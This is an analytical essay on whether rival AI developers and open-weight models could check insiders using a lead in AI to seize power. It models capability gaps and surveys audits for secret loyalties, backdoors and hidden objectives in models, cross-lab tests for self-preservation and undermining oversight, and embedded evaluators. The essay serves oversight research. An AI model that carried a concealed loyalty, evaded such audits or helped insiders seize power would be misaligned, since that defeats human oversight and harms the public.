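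Goldstein and Salib describe a possible future that clearly separates the two kinds of power. In their scenario, four AI companies have automated about 6% of a much larger world economy by 2045. Each takes in $10 trillion a year, but competition holds its profits to about 1% of revenue. The companies have no monopoly power but are, in the essay's words, "immensely powerful". Competition has cut their profits but left them with the AI workforce that earns the revenue. However, each has three rivals of similar size, so the first condition for the check could easily hold.

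Fast following is therefore better evidence that strong AI will be widely available after a delay than that several companies will share the frontier. Davidson and colleagues' argument from rising costs is about the frontier, and Goldstein and Salib accept that competing there is enormously expensive and count roughly four companies doing it. Losing one or two of those companies would have little effect on prices but could remove half or more of the near-peer rivals.

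### What open-weight models add

If the number of frontier companies did shrink, people would still have the models that developers had already published. A closed rival can switch off its service, refuse a customer or quietly replace the model behind it. A developer can't do any of this to someone who has downloaded its model's weights and has the computers to run them. If it changed its mind about publishing, it could take the files off Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, but couldn't delete the copies on other people's machines.

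Open-weight models matter most if the closed companies can't or won't help. A bank, a parliament's research office or a foreign government could use one to search its own software for flaws without any AI company's permission, and could keep using the exact version it had tested. When a model runs on the developer's servers, the customer has to trust that it hasn't changed since it was audited.

Defenders can study an open-weight model more closely than a closed one, because they can see its internal calculations as well as its answers. They can also retrain it on their own code, or remove refusals that get in the way of legitimate security work. Attackers can do the same, which is one drawback of publishing a model. A closed developer may offer some of this to selected customers, but it decides who gets access and can change the terms.

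Many people already know how to adapt models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. It found a growing group of developers who take a company's model and retrain it for a new purpose, or store its parameters less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Much of this activity is meant to save money or generate images, and it doesn't show that anyone is preparing to defend a government.

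OECD economists say open models lower entry costs and make users less dependent on a few providers. Companies that keep their own models closed benefit too, since they can start from a published model instead of paying to train everything themselves.

### Why they are a limited check

An open-weight model is usually months behind the frontier when it comes out, and it falls further behind as the frontier advances. If developers stopped releasing open models when the best one was four months behind, and the leader kept improving at the same speed, the gap would be 16 months a year later. Defenders could keep retraining the old model, but large improvements would take more computing power than most of them have.

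Defenders who use open-weight models need computing power to run many copies, just as closed rivals do, and searching all of a country's military software would take large data centres. *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets* (Küsters and Kullas, 2026) reports a dramatic rise in the use of open, efficient models since 2024, but calls computing power the most significant bottleneck. Big cloud companies and governments own most of the data centres, so defenders with free weights still depend on powerful institutions, but have more of them to choose from.

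A published model may also contain dispositions its maker built in. Smith and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek's model, which users found wouldn't discuss Tiananmen Square. Anyone could discover that by asking. A backdoor, which changes a model's behaviour only on a few rare inputs, would be much harder to find because ordinary use would never trigger it. A full secret loyalty could be harder still to find, since it wouldn't be tied to particular inputs.

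Having the weights doesn't guarantee that an auditor could find either. The training data might help more. Davidson and colleagues suggest that creating a secret loyalty might require such unusual training that someone with access to the data could spot it easily. But publishers increasingly withhold their data. Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed training data fell from 79% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025. There are exceptions, including the fully open models of the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, but Smith and colleagues say that such projects generally get less attention and use than big companies' models.

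The number of models on a website can overstate how many are independent. Longpre and colleagues' data covers 851,000 models, many of them adaptations of a much smaller number of originals. Davidson and colleagues consider the possibility that someone could design a secret loyalty to survive retraining. If one popular original had such a loyalty, thousands of its descendants might share it, and a defender who used one descendant to check another's work would learn very little.

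The supply of new models also depends on a few companies. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40% to 60% of downloads. Chinese companies have since taken over much of their role. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, those from China had 17% of downloads, including nearly 10% for DeepSeek alone, and those from the United States had 16%. Most of the rest came from individual users and international online groups, who often repackage other people's models. Downloads are an imperfect measure of use, but the change is large. Over the whole period since 2020, the American share was more than four times the Chinese share.

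Meta has moved its flagship models to closed release, despite Zuckerberg's 2024 defence of publishing them, so a company's present policy can't be assumed to be a permanent part of the check. Smith and colleagues describe the choice between open and closed release as a strategic one that depends on a company's business model, regulation and long-term position. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai could decide to stop publishing their models for similar reasons, or their government could force them to stop.

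Relying on Chinese models has one advantage for people resisting a power grab in the United States. An American executive would find it hard to pressure the developers, and has had no obvious chance to train a loyalty into their models, unless one got in through distillation. But American agencies would have their own reasons to distrust a Chinese model, and might refuse to run it on sensitive systems even in an emergency. They could reduce the risk by running it on computers with no network connection and using it only to flag suspicious code, which people could then check.

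## How a lead of months can become a large gap in capability

People who doubt that rivals would be a reliable check often agree that followers are only months behind. They worry that a month may soon bring far more progress than it does now. If AI systems took over the work of improving AI, the leader might make years of progress, at recent rates, before its nearest rival reached the point where the leader started.

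### From lead to gap

A follower four months behind is where the leader was four months ago, so the capability gap between them is whatever progress the leader has made since. In symbols, the gap G at time t is

G(t) = ∫ s(u) du, from u = t − L to u = t,

where L is the lead and s is the leader's speed, as a multiple of the recent rate of progress. In other words, the gap is the leader's speed added up over the length of the lead. If the speed is steady, the gap is simply s × L. A four-month lead is then worth four months of progress at normal speed, and 36 months, or three years, at nine times normal speed.

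The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra made this argument in 2026 on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She agrees that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of each other for the last couple of years. But she thinks that if a company has a lead of a few months around the time AI matches human AI researchers, there is a good chance it would quickly build a system vastly more powerful than any competitor's.

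Cotra compares defenders to police officers, who need cars to catch criminals in cars. People will increasingly need AI to patch software as fast as other AI finds flaws in it, to spot subtle fraud, and to filter out very persuasive propaganda. If one company's AI were far ahead, no other AI could do these jobs against it, and the only adequate protection from the company would be the company's own product. Police forces and armies might buy that product without knowing whom it obeyed. Or the company might keep it to itself and use it to develop weapons that could threaten the US military.

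Cotra says that all this depends on how quickly AI progress speeds up, which in the formula is s. (Her remedies, which include making companies sell any model they use internally, aim at the gap between insiders and everyone else.)

### How fast progress could become

In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues cited an estimate from Davidson's then-unpublished work of a 40% chance that better software alone would bring three years of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI systems took over all AI research and development. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three years after GPT-2, a model whose writing often became incoherent within a page. If progress sped up that much, a rival four months behind the leader could have a capability gap as large as the one between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. More or better chips would speed up progress further.

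The estimate applies only once AI does all the research and people no longer slow it down. It also implies a 60% chance that those four months would bring less than three years' worth of software progress.

A feedback loop could speed up progress this much. More efficient software lets the same chips run more AI systems doing research, which then make the software even more efficient. Whether the loop accelerates or slows depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find.

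A simple model makes this clearer. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. Each new doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But there are now twice as many AI researchers to do it, so the time it takes changes by a factor of

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

If r is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last. If r is below 1, each takes longer.

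To convert doublings into years of progress, suppose that software efficiency normally triples each year, in line with the lower of Epoch AI's estimates, so that it doubles about every seven and a half months. *AI 2027*, a detailed fictional forecast by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), attributes about half of current AI progress to software and half to growing computing power. Three years of total progress would then require about nine and a half doublings of software efficiency alone. Suppose also that automation cuts the time for the first doubling to one month.

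| Returns to research (r) | Time each doubling takes, compared with the one before | Months to make three years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 22 |
| 1 | the same | 9.5 |
| 1.5 | 21% shorter | 4.3 |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 3.3 |

So the same initial speed-up produces three years of progress in either a little over three months or nearly two years, depending on a number that is hard to measure in advance. The historical record covers a time when people did the research and the supply of chips was growing quickly, so it is hard to tell from it what AI researchers could achieve with a fixed supply.

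In the model, twice as many AI researchers also means twice as much research. The loop would be slower than that, because researchers need chips for their experiments as well as for thinking. In *AI 2027*, a fictional company called OpenBrain gets a workforce equivalent to 50,000 copies of the best human programmer, each working at 30 times human speed. Its software progress becomes only four times as fast, because coding wasn't the only thing limiting research. Later the company has 300,000 copies of a model that is better at AI research than any human and thinks about 50 times as fast. Its software progress is still only about 50 times as fast, because it doesn't have enough computing power to run all the experiments it could.

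Kokotajlo and the other forecasters are very uncertain about these speeds. In their scenario, AI goes from mostly doing a research engineer's job to beating humans at everything in about a year. They think this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, which means it could take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. A four-month lead would be longer than the whole process at the fast end, but only a small part of it at the slow end.

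### The gap in AI 2027

The forecasters imagine OpenBrain's competitors three to nine months behind it. That roughly matches the gaps that public scores now suggest for most developers, so OpenBrain doesn't start the story unusually dominant. It gets much further ahead because its AI speeds up its research before any competitor's AI does the same.

In July 2027 of the story, the other American companies release systems that come close to what OpenBrain had in January. They are still about six months behind, but those months were unusually productive. OpenBrain's software progress was three times as fast as it would have been without AI in January, four times in March and ten times in June. If each figure holds until the next one, the gap in software is

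3 + 3 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 10 = 28 months of progress.

Computing power grows at its ordinary rate in the story, so the overall gap is about 17 months, well short of three years. That is still nearly three times the gap a six-month lead would produce at normal speed. The trailing companies see that they are losing and ask for regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but by then OpenBrain has the president's support.

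The story's leading Chinese company, DeepCent, shows how a follower can fall further behind even after the leader's methods leak. DeepCent has stolen an OpenBrain model and is only two months behind, but it has about half as much computing power. AI speeds up its software progress 10 times, compared with 25 times at OpenBrain. At those rates, the software gap grows each month by 15 months' worth of unaided progress. Companies with similar models but different numbers of chips therefore don't stay near-peers in software for long.

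### How long the gap would last

A large gap can be temporary. Suppose the leader progresses at nine times normal speed for four months and then returns to normal speed, perhaps because it has found most of the improvements that its chips allow. A rival four months behind has the same burst four months later. The table measures progress in months at normal speed, starting from the leader's level when its burst begins.

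| Month | Leader's level | Follower's level | Capability gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4 | 4 months |
| 2 | 18 | −2 | 20 months |
| 4 | 36 | 0 | 36 months |
| 6 | 38 | 18 | 20 months |
| 8 | 40 | 36 | 4 months |

From month one to month seven the gap is more than a year, and for three of those months it is more than two years. By month eight it is back to four months. The lead stays at four months throughout, so someone who measured only the lead would miss the change. If rivals can act as a check only when they are within a year of the leader, the check fails for half a year and then works again.

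A shorter lead keeps the gap much smaller. If the follower is only seven weeks behind, roughly the difference that public scores suggested between OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026, the gap in this example never goes much above 14 months. A longer lead makes the large gap last longer but doesn't raise its peak much. For someone who depends on a model seven months behind, the gap would peak at 39 months, stay there for three months, and not return to its original size until month 11.

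Many people who are not AI developers would be in something like that position, because developers use new models internally before releasing them. Davidson and colleagues note that Anthropic developed Claude 3.5 Sonnet between January and March 2024 and released it in June. OpenAI demonstrated o3 in December 2024 and still hadn't released it when their report came out the following April. Even the leader's own customers are therefore months behind its insiders, and those months would matter much more when AI is progressing quickly. A rival developer also has unreleased models, which is one reason it would be a better check than a government agency that can only buy released ones.

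The gap closes in the example only because the leader slows down. If the leader kept going at nine times normal speed, the gap would stay at three years even after the follower sped up too. If the leader kept accelerating, the gap would keep growing.

There is some reason to expect the leader's progress to slow. In an example from *AI 2027*, research suddenly goes a hundred times faster. If the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 had been halving every year, it would now halve every few days, but perhaps only five to ten times before researchers ran out of improvements to find. A follower that got the same speed-up later could catch up while the leader was stuck at that limit.

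But the limit may not be close. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, distinguish a loop in software alone from one that also improves chip technology and one that covers the whole industry, including chip manufacturing. They think each loop could increase effective compute (computing power adjusted for software efficiency) by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude before it reached physical limits. At the ninefold yearly rate implied above, three years of progress is a factor of about 700, or less than three orders of magnitude. If their figures are even roughly right, the leader would still be far from physical limits after four months, though a shortage of chips or good ideas might stop it.

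They also expect a software explosion to concentrate power in one country or company, and an industry-wide one to spread it across many countries. A company can improve its software alone, but to make far more chips it needs suppliers, factories and governments, any of which could refuse or also sell to its rivals.

### What insiders could do in those months

Insiders with a temporary advantage would have to use it before it ran out, and some routes to power are much slower than others. Davidson and colleagues expect advanced AI to do a month's or even a year's worth of thinking in a day. But a plan can also depend on deliveries, construction, official approvals and other people's decisions, which extra thinking speeds up much less.

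Hacking has few such delays. A company could use its newest model to find flaws in military networks as soon as training finished. The defence officials in *AI 2027* wonder whether a six-month lead in AI would be enough to leave an opponent "blind and defenseless", and a shorter lead might be enough when AI is advancing quickly. Davidson and colleagues suggest that hackers, like ordinary coup plotters, might need to control only a fraction of the armed forces.

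Hacking the military could help insiders seize power only if the armed forces already have enough autonomous weapons to be worth capturing. Hackers who broke into the systems of an army made up mostly of people could disrupt its communications or forge orders, but they would still need soldiers to obey them. A burst of AI progress before armies had automated would therefore be less dangerous than the same burst ten years later.

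New weapons would take longer. Suppose that at month four the leader has a weapon design three years ahead of anyone else's, and needs a year to set up production. The first weapons arrive at month 16, long after the capability gap has closed. If a follower reaches the same level at month eight and immediately starts building countermeasures, which also take a year, it still won't have them until month 20. For the four months in between, nobody can stop the leader's weapons, even though the follower can use its own AI to understand them fully.

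Political control often takes the longest to gain. A model might give good advice on winning over officials or finding gaps in a constitution, but elections, appointments and court cases would still take their usual time. Government purchasing is slow too. Even in AI 2027, the US Department of Defense is slow to adopt OpenBrain's models because of its bureaucracy and procurement process. A company that needed ministries to install its AI before it could seize power would probably have to keep its lead for years.

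Even if the gap later closed, insiders could use it to do something with lasting effects, such as giving a model a secret loyalty to them. If they did this at month four, the loyalty would only have to get past auditors with much weaker AI, and the model could then spread through government for years. Once rivals were close again, they could help if someone asked them to retest the model. An audit at month nine, using AI almost as good as the leader's, might find what an audit at month five had missed, so it would be a mistake to treat a pass at month five as final.

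The insiders might also use those months to keep rivals from catching up, for instance by getting their chips taken away. The table assumes that the follower can have its own burst. If the leader could prevent that, a gap of a few months could become permanent.

### The debate about a decisive advantage

*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) discusses whether the leading AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority for complete world domination. Its fifth chapter suggests that a project whose strong superintelligence was just months ahead of any competing system might gain this advantage, because it could use those months to deal with potential rivals.

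This standard is higher than a power grab requires. Insiders who wanted to take over one country would not need to be able to defeat every other country. So even if no company will ever be able to conquer the world, it would not follow that close rivals make a coup impossible.

*Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, a table on a personal wiki, compares the best-known positions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, expects AI to pass a critical threshold before it has changed the world much, with one project suddenly far ahead of everyone else combined. The economist Robin Hanson expects big changes before any such threshold and probably no intelligence explosion. If Hanson is right, s never gets very high and a lead of months remains a small gap in capability.

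The alignment researcher Paul Christiano and Daniel Kokotajlo, later one of the AI 2027 forecasters, have more similar views. According to the table, both expect AI to transform the world gradually at first, and both expect an intelligence explosion without a sudden jump by one project. They still disagree about whether a single project could get massively ahead. That question, rather than whether AI progress will accelerate, matters most for a check by rivals, because someone can expect very fast progress and still think that rivals will keep up.

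*Soft-hard takeoff*, a set of notes on the debate, suggests Christiano's reasoning may be that the runners-up will have AI almost as capable as the leader's, so they can fight back fairly effectively. In the eight-month example, this is true at the beginning and the end, but not in the middle. The reasoning would hold throughout if the speed-up were mild or the leader's discoveries spread within weeks.

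Cotton-Barratt and Ord, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, similarly argued that in a slow transition, a company that developed human-level AI commercially would probably license copies to others, and competitors might have time to develop systems as capable. They thought this would keep something closer to the existing balance of power, at least in the short term, though they weren't sure that having several powerful projects would be better overall.

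Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, responded to people who found the prospect of gradual progress reassuring. He argued that several times in the previous 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the entire world as it was 30 years earlier. He noted that the best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. He estimated that if 1939 Germany had travelled back to 1910, it would have had about a 90% chance of defeating the rest of the world combined.

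A 30-year lead would therefore have been decisive, but no country ever got one. Christiano expected AI to bring something like the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. At those speeds, 30 years of progress would take between about four months and three years, and companies sometimes get that far ahead of competitors. Kokotajlo put the chance that one AI project could gain a decisive advantage at 30% or more, even if Christiano was right about gradual progress. He calls this an argument by analogy and says he is not a historian, so the warship example is more useful as an illustration than as evidence for his estimate.

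Kokotajlo argues that a leading project could pull ahead of each competitor while making only a small share of all discoveries, because it can use everything that is published plus the discoveries it keeps to itself. He is answering the common objection that no single project could out-invent the rest of the world. Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology at home and failed, because entrepreneurs and spies carried it abroad over several decades. A company would have to keep its secrets for only a few years, or even months. Soviet spies got inside the Manhattan Project, but the Soviet Union still built its first bomb four years after the United States did.

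Kokotajlo has since accepted that part of this argument was wrong, because he had treated a lead in secret discoveries as if it were a lead in time. When everyone innovates ten times as fast, a company needs ten times as many secrets to stay a year ahead, so leads in time tend to shrink as progress speeds up. He compares projects that keep all their discoveries secret to two identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but they stay three seconds apart. If most of the speed came from published research, which helps both projects, the time between them would fall sharply.

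The correction makes rival developers look like a better check, but it doesn't remove the problem. For someone trying to stop a coup, the important gap is the difference in what the two AI systems can do. If nine tenths of new discoveries are public, that gap grows much more slowly than the eight-month example suggests, but if nearly all of them are secret, the example is about right. Automating the research would probably lead to more secrecy.

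Followers might also pool their research to match the leader. Kokotajlo doubted in 2019 that this would work, because he thought AI progress depended on a few talented people talking face to face. This objection is weaker if AI systems do the research, since companies could combine their chips and run the best model on all of them. But they would have to agree quickly, and the combined project would have powerful insiders of its own.

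### Whether research has begun to speed up

By April 2026, some forecasters expected automated research sooner than they had a few months earlier. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. He defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Eli Lifland, another AI 2027 forecaster, moved his median from early 2032 to mid-2030.

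The change came partly from new measurements, which showed METR's time horizon growing faster than Kokotajlo and Lifland had thought. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of its doubling time from five and a half months to four, and Lifland cut his to four and a half. The change also came from Kokotajlo's judgement of how good an automated coder has to be. He had thought it would need to succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person three years, but he lowered that to one year because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The earlier and later dates therefore refer to slightly different levels of ability.

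Kokotajlo also mentions that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was bringing in over $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release. This is good evidence that programmers find it useful, but much weaker evidence of how fast AI research is going, since even the superhuman programmers in AI 2027 make software progress only four times as fast.

These forecasts are mainly about when the burst might start, but the size of the gap depends on how fast progress is after that. Kokotajlo estimates that an automated coder would arrive in 2028 if events kept moving at about 65% of the speed in AI 2027. In that scenario, getting from a superhuman coder to AI that is much better than the best human at every cognitive task takes nine months. If that stage also ran at 65% of the speed, it would take about 14 months, and a four-month lead would cover less of it.

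Released models show no sign of a burst as large as Davidson's estimate. Between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 16 points a year, close to the average of 14 since September 2024. At nine times the average rate, it would have risen by 42 points in four months. A burst that had just started inside a company might not have reached its released models yet, but one that started a year earlier probably would have.

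Steady progress so far is weaker evidence about what full automation would do. Suppose AI does a fraction f of the work of research instantly, and people do the rest at their usual speed. Research as a whole then goes

1 ÷ (1 − f)

times as fast. If AI does half the work, research is twice as fast. At three quarters it is four times as fast, and reaching nine times takes nearly 89%. This is too simple, because people whose old tasks disappear can help with the tasks that remain, and because experiments take time whoever designs them. But it shows how most of the acceleration could come late. A company that went from automating none of its research to automating half would double its speed, and so would one that went from 90% to 95%. The second company would need to automate only a twentieth of the work to do it, and a rival a few months behind would have little time to respond.

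## Whether rivals would notice a power grab

Rivals can't respond to an attempt they don't know about. They might notice that the leading company's AI has suddenly become much better, or that the company's insiders are using it illegitimately. A jump in capability would probably be easier to detect, but it wouldn't be evidence of a plot, because every developer is trying to get ahead.

### What rivals can see from outside

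A rival learns most about a competitor from its products. It can buy access to a new model on the day the model goes on sale and test it at length. Many customers use models from several companies, so they can tell a rival what the others offer. They may also complain publicly if a model starts behaving strangely.

Large data centres are hard to hide, because they need planning permission, a lot of electricity, and chips from suppliers that sell to the whole industry. Job advertisements show whom a company wants to hire. If a leading developer stopped hiring researchers while its models kept improving, its rivals might suspect that AI had taken over much of the research, or they might conclude that the developer was short of money.

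None of these signs shows what a company is doing with its chips. Davidson and colleagues use an estimate that the largest AI company will have the equivalent of a million to ten billion workers by 2030. If the true figure is 100 million, insiders who diverted 1% of the computing power would have the equivalent of a million workers for a secret project. The company's electricity use wouldn't need to change, since those chips would otherwise be running other work. A cloud company that rents out the chips knows how many its customer is using, but usually not what for.

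Davidson and colleagues therefore want developers to tell trusted outsiders who is using their AI systems, for what, and with how much computing power. These outsiders include government officials, legislators from all the major parties and independent auditors, but not rival developers, who would have to rely on a redacted public version of this information or someone else's warning. In the AXRP interview, Davidson says that monitoring large uses of computing power would also help to catch AI systems acting on their own. But someone looking for a coup has to examine uses that the company's leaders have authorised, which a search for unauthorised uses might skip.

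Employees could give a plot away. Filan thinks that if a company told its whole staff about a planned coup, the news would get out, and that people moving between companies would help it spread. Davidson agrees, but doesn't think the job changes matter, because employees are part of the wider society and would talk about something so remarkable. Leaks are a reassuring check only if the plotters need many people, though, and a few executives whose AI systems did the work might not have to tell anyone else.

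Employees may also be unsure what they're allowed to tell outsiders. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three people who it said had broken its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account. Davidson and colleagues recommend secure reporting channels and protection from retaliation, which would help employees who had seen something worrying to report it without risking their careers.

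Another proposal is to configure AI systems to alert independent outsiders if anyone asks for help with a coup. That might catch a junior employee, or an executive who couldn't change the model. Insiders who controlled the model's training could presumably remove the behaviour first.

### Models that stay inside the company

A rival that tests only released models can miss more advanced ones that its competitor already has. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3 each existed for at least a few months before their developers released them. More recently, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and revealed five days later that a more powerful, unreleased model had produced a proof for one of mathematics' seven Millennium Prize problems, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports. Rivals who had spent those five days measuring themselves against Astra were not comparing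 themselves with OpenAI's most powerful model, and they found out because OpenAI chose to announce it.

A restricted release can hide some abilities of a model that is already on sale. OpenAI limited Astra's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations instead of the public. Both companies had good reason to fear misuse, but a rival without special access can't measure the abilities that would matter most in an attack on military networks. Restricted releases also make secrecy look normal, so insiders who wanted to keep a model for themselves could cite the same fear of misuse as a careful company.

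California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required some disclosure about internal models since January 2026. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from using models internally. They must also regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of these internal risks, and report serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Competitors don't see the summaries. The Act doesn't require developers to announce a new internal model or publish what it can do. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes help with biological weapons and models that escape control, among other things, but doesn't mention insiders seizing power.

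Public disclosure is mostly voluntary. In September 2026 Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios that the company had no formal policy for publicly reporting serious AI incidents. He would have preferred one, and said OpenAI wasn't the only company without one.

An outsider who assesses several companies may still not tell rivals how those companies compare. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot of outside risk assessment at AI companies. METR says it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between them on capabilities or safety. That probably made it easier for competitors to take part, but a comparison of capabilities would show a rival that one company had pulled far ahead.

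### Searching a model for a secret loyalty

Rivals could use a secretly loyal model every day without noticing anything wrong. Near-peer rivals are among the few organisations with the expertise and the AI to search properly for a secret loyalty. But they would need more access than ordinary users have, and a company would rather give that access to any other auditor than to a competitor.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues tested how much access matters. They trained a model to give answers that the scoring systems used in training would wrongly rate highly, then asked teams who didn't know this objective to find it. Davidson and colleagues report that the teams with access to the training data succeeded, while a team that could only question the model from outside failed. With so few teams, luck or skill could account for some of the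 difference. Still, a rival that buys access like any other customer can only question the model from outside, as the failed team did.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test with an AI system as the auditor. They made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, which ranged from fairly harmless ones, such as flattery, to a secret geopolitical loyalty. The models didn't admit to the behaviour when asked directly. The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questioned each model at length and then made ten guesses about what it was hiding. The researchers counted the audit as a success if any guess was right, and repeated it 16 times for each model and set of tools.

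The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time using only ordinary conversation. The best additional tool, which used another AI to write many varied prompts, raised that to 58%. Success varied widely between behaviours. In ordinary conversation, the agent found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64.

The test behind these percentages was easier than a real audit in one respect, because every model had something to find and only one of the agent's ten guesses had to be right. A company auditing a competitor's product wouldn't know whether there was anything to find, and couldn't publish ten accusations in the hope that one was true. But the agent was a small model working to a fixed budget, and a rival that seriously suspected a coup could use its best model and spend thousands of times as much. That might not help with every behaviour,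 since the agent sometimes had useful evidence and failed to draw the right conclusion from it.

More access to the model didn't always help. Tools for examining a model's internal calculations improved the results for some of the models, but overall did worse than the best tools that worked from outside the model. This is consistent with Marks and colleagues' result, because Sheshadri and colleagues' agent never saw the training data. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, likewise found that audits from outside the model rarely detected its secret loyalty to a politician, but checks of the training data could identify the examples responsible.

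So a rival would probably gain more from seeing the training data than the model's internals, but the data is among a developer's most valuable secrets. Davidson and colleagues would like auditors to see more still, including the training code, the record of changes to it, and logs of what researchers and AI systems did during development. They suggest that an AI system that couldn't leak confidential information might read the sensitive material and answer the auditors' questions. If a rival supplied that system, a company might get an expert second opinion without letting its competitor's staff see the material. Both sides would have to be satisfied that the system couldn't leak and that nobody had tampered with its answers.

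An audit covers only the version of the model that the auditor examined. Davidson and colleagues propose recording a digital fingerprint of each model's weights straight after training and keeping copies in several safe places. Anyone could later check that the model in use was the one that passed.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In early summer 2025, two near-peer rivals, OpenAI and Anthropic, tried a limited version of this kind of scrutiny by each running its in-house safety tests on the other's models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half. Anthropic's researchers looked for sycophancy, self-preservation, whistleblowing and willingness to help people misuse the model. They also tested abilities that a model could use to undermine safety tests and human oversight. They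 ran the tests in simulated settings, with some of the safeguards around the models disabled.

The companies published their findings on the same day in August. The exercise, which OpenAI (2025) called the first of its kind, is good evidence that fierce competitors can agree to examine each other's products and publish the results, but much weaker evidence that they would find a plot to seize power. It covered only publicly released models, so neither company tested whatever the other was using internally. Anthropic's list of subjects didn't include loyalty to a particular person. OpenAI had also launched GPT-5 before the findings came out, so the published results were about its older models.

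A future exercise could fix some of this by including internal models and training data. But a company's leaders would have to agree to it, and insiders who were hiding something could refuse, citing trade secrets. Rivals would at least notice the refusal if such tests had become routine, but it would look unremarkable if only two companies had ever done one.

### Evaluators inside the companies

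In 2026 several developers promised independent evaluators some of the access they wouldn't give a competitor. Earlier arrangements show how little a company might concede. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's public account. METR disclosed this in a note in the account.

On 12 September, Dario Amodei pledged to embed independent evaluators in Anthropic, with access like an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, executives of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House document that included a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

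Anthropic has kept much of its promise. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October six METR employees received office space, company hardware and about as much access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors have. METR can publish its findings without prior approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in categories agreed in advance, and METR can complain publicly if it thinks the redactions go too far (Clubic, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*). Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues.

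METR's team can't routinely see the design of Anthropic's models, because the company fears leaks through evaluators who may also work for its competitors. Anthropic also treats details of training and computing power as commercial secrets, so the public reports may include little about how it uses its chips. A rival could therefore learn that METR was satisfied with Anthropic's safety practices without learning how far ahead Anthropic was.

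Anthropic's other choice of evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, drew objections. Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes an open letter in which evaluators said that anyone embedded in an AI company should have no other major commercial ties to it.

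OpenAI had tried embedding outside evaluators before the pledges. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and the research non-profit Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring AI agents. They saw internal code and documentation and talked to some technical staff. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary and couldn't disclose what OpenAI had redacted from it, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

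On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research will have a team of six people at the company for four months. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will spend six weeks assessing OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire will analyse the internals of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but says their access is nothing like an employee's. He points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

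Critics particularly object to OpenAI's control over conversations. Evaluators can't read Slack, the employees' internal messaging system. Apollo's team must also inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone who approaches them without OpenAI's advance approval. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to more people (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). The notification rule may be only a nuisance for ordinary safety problems, but it would be a serious obstacle for an employee who wanted to report the company's leaders.

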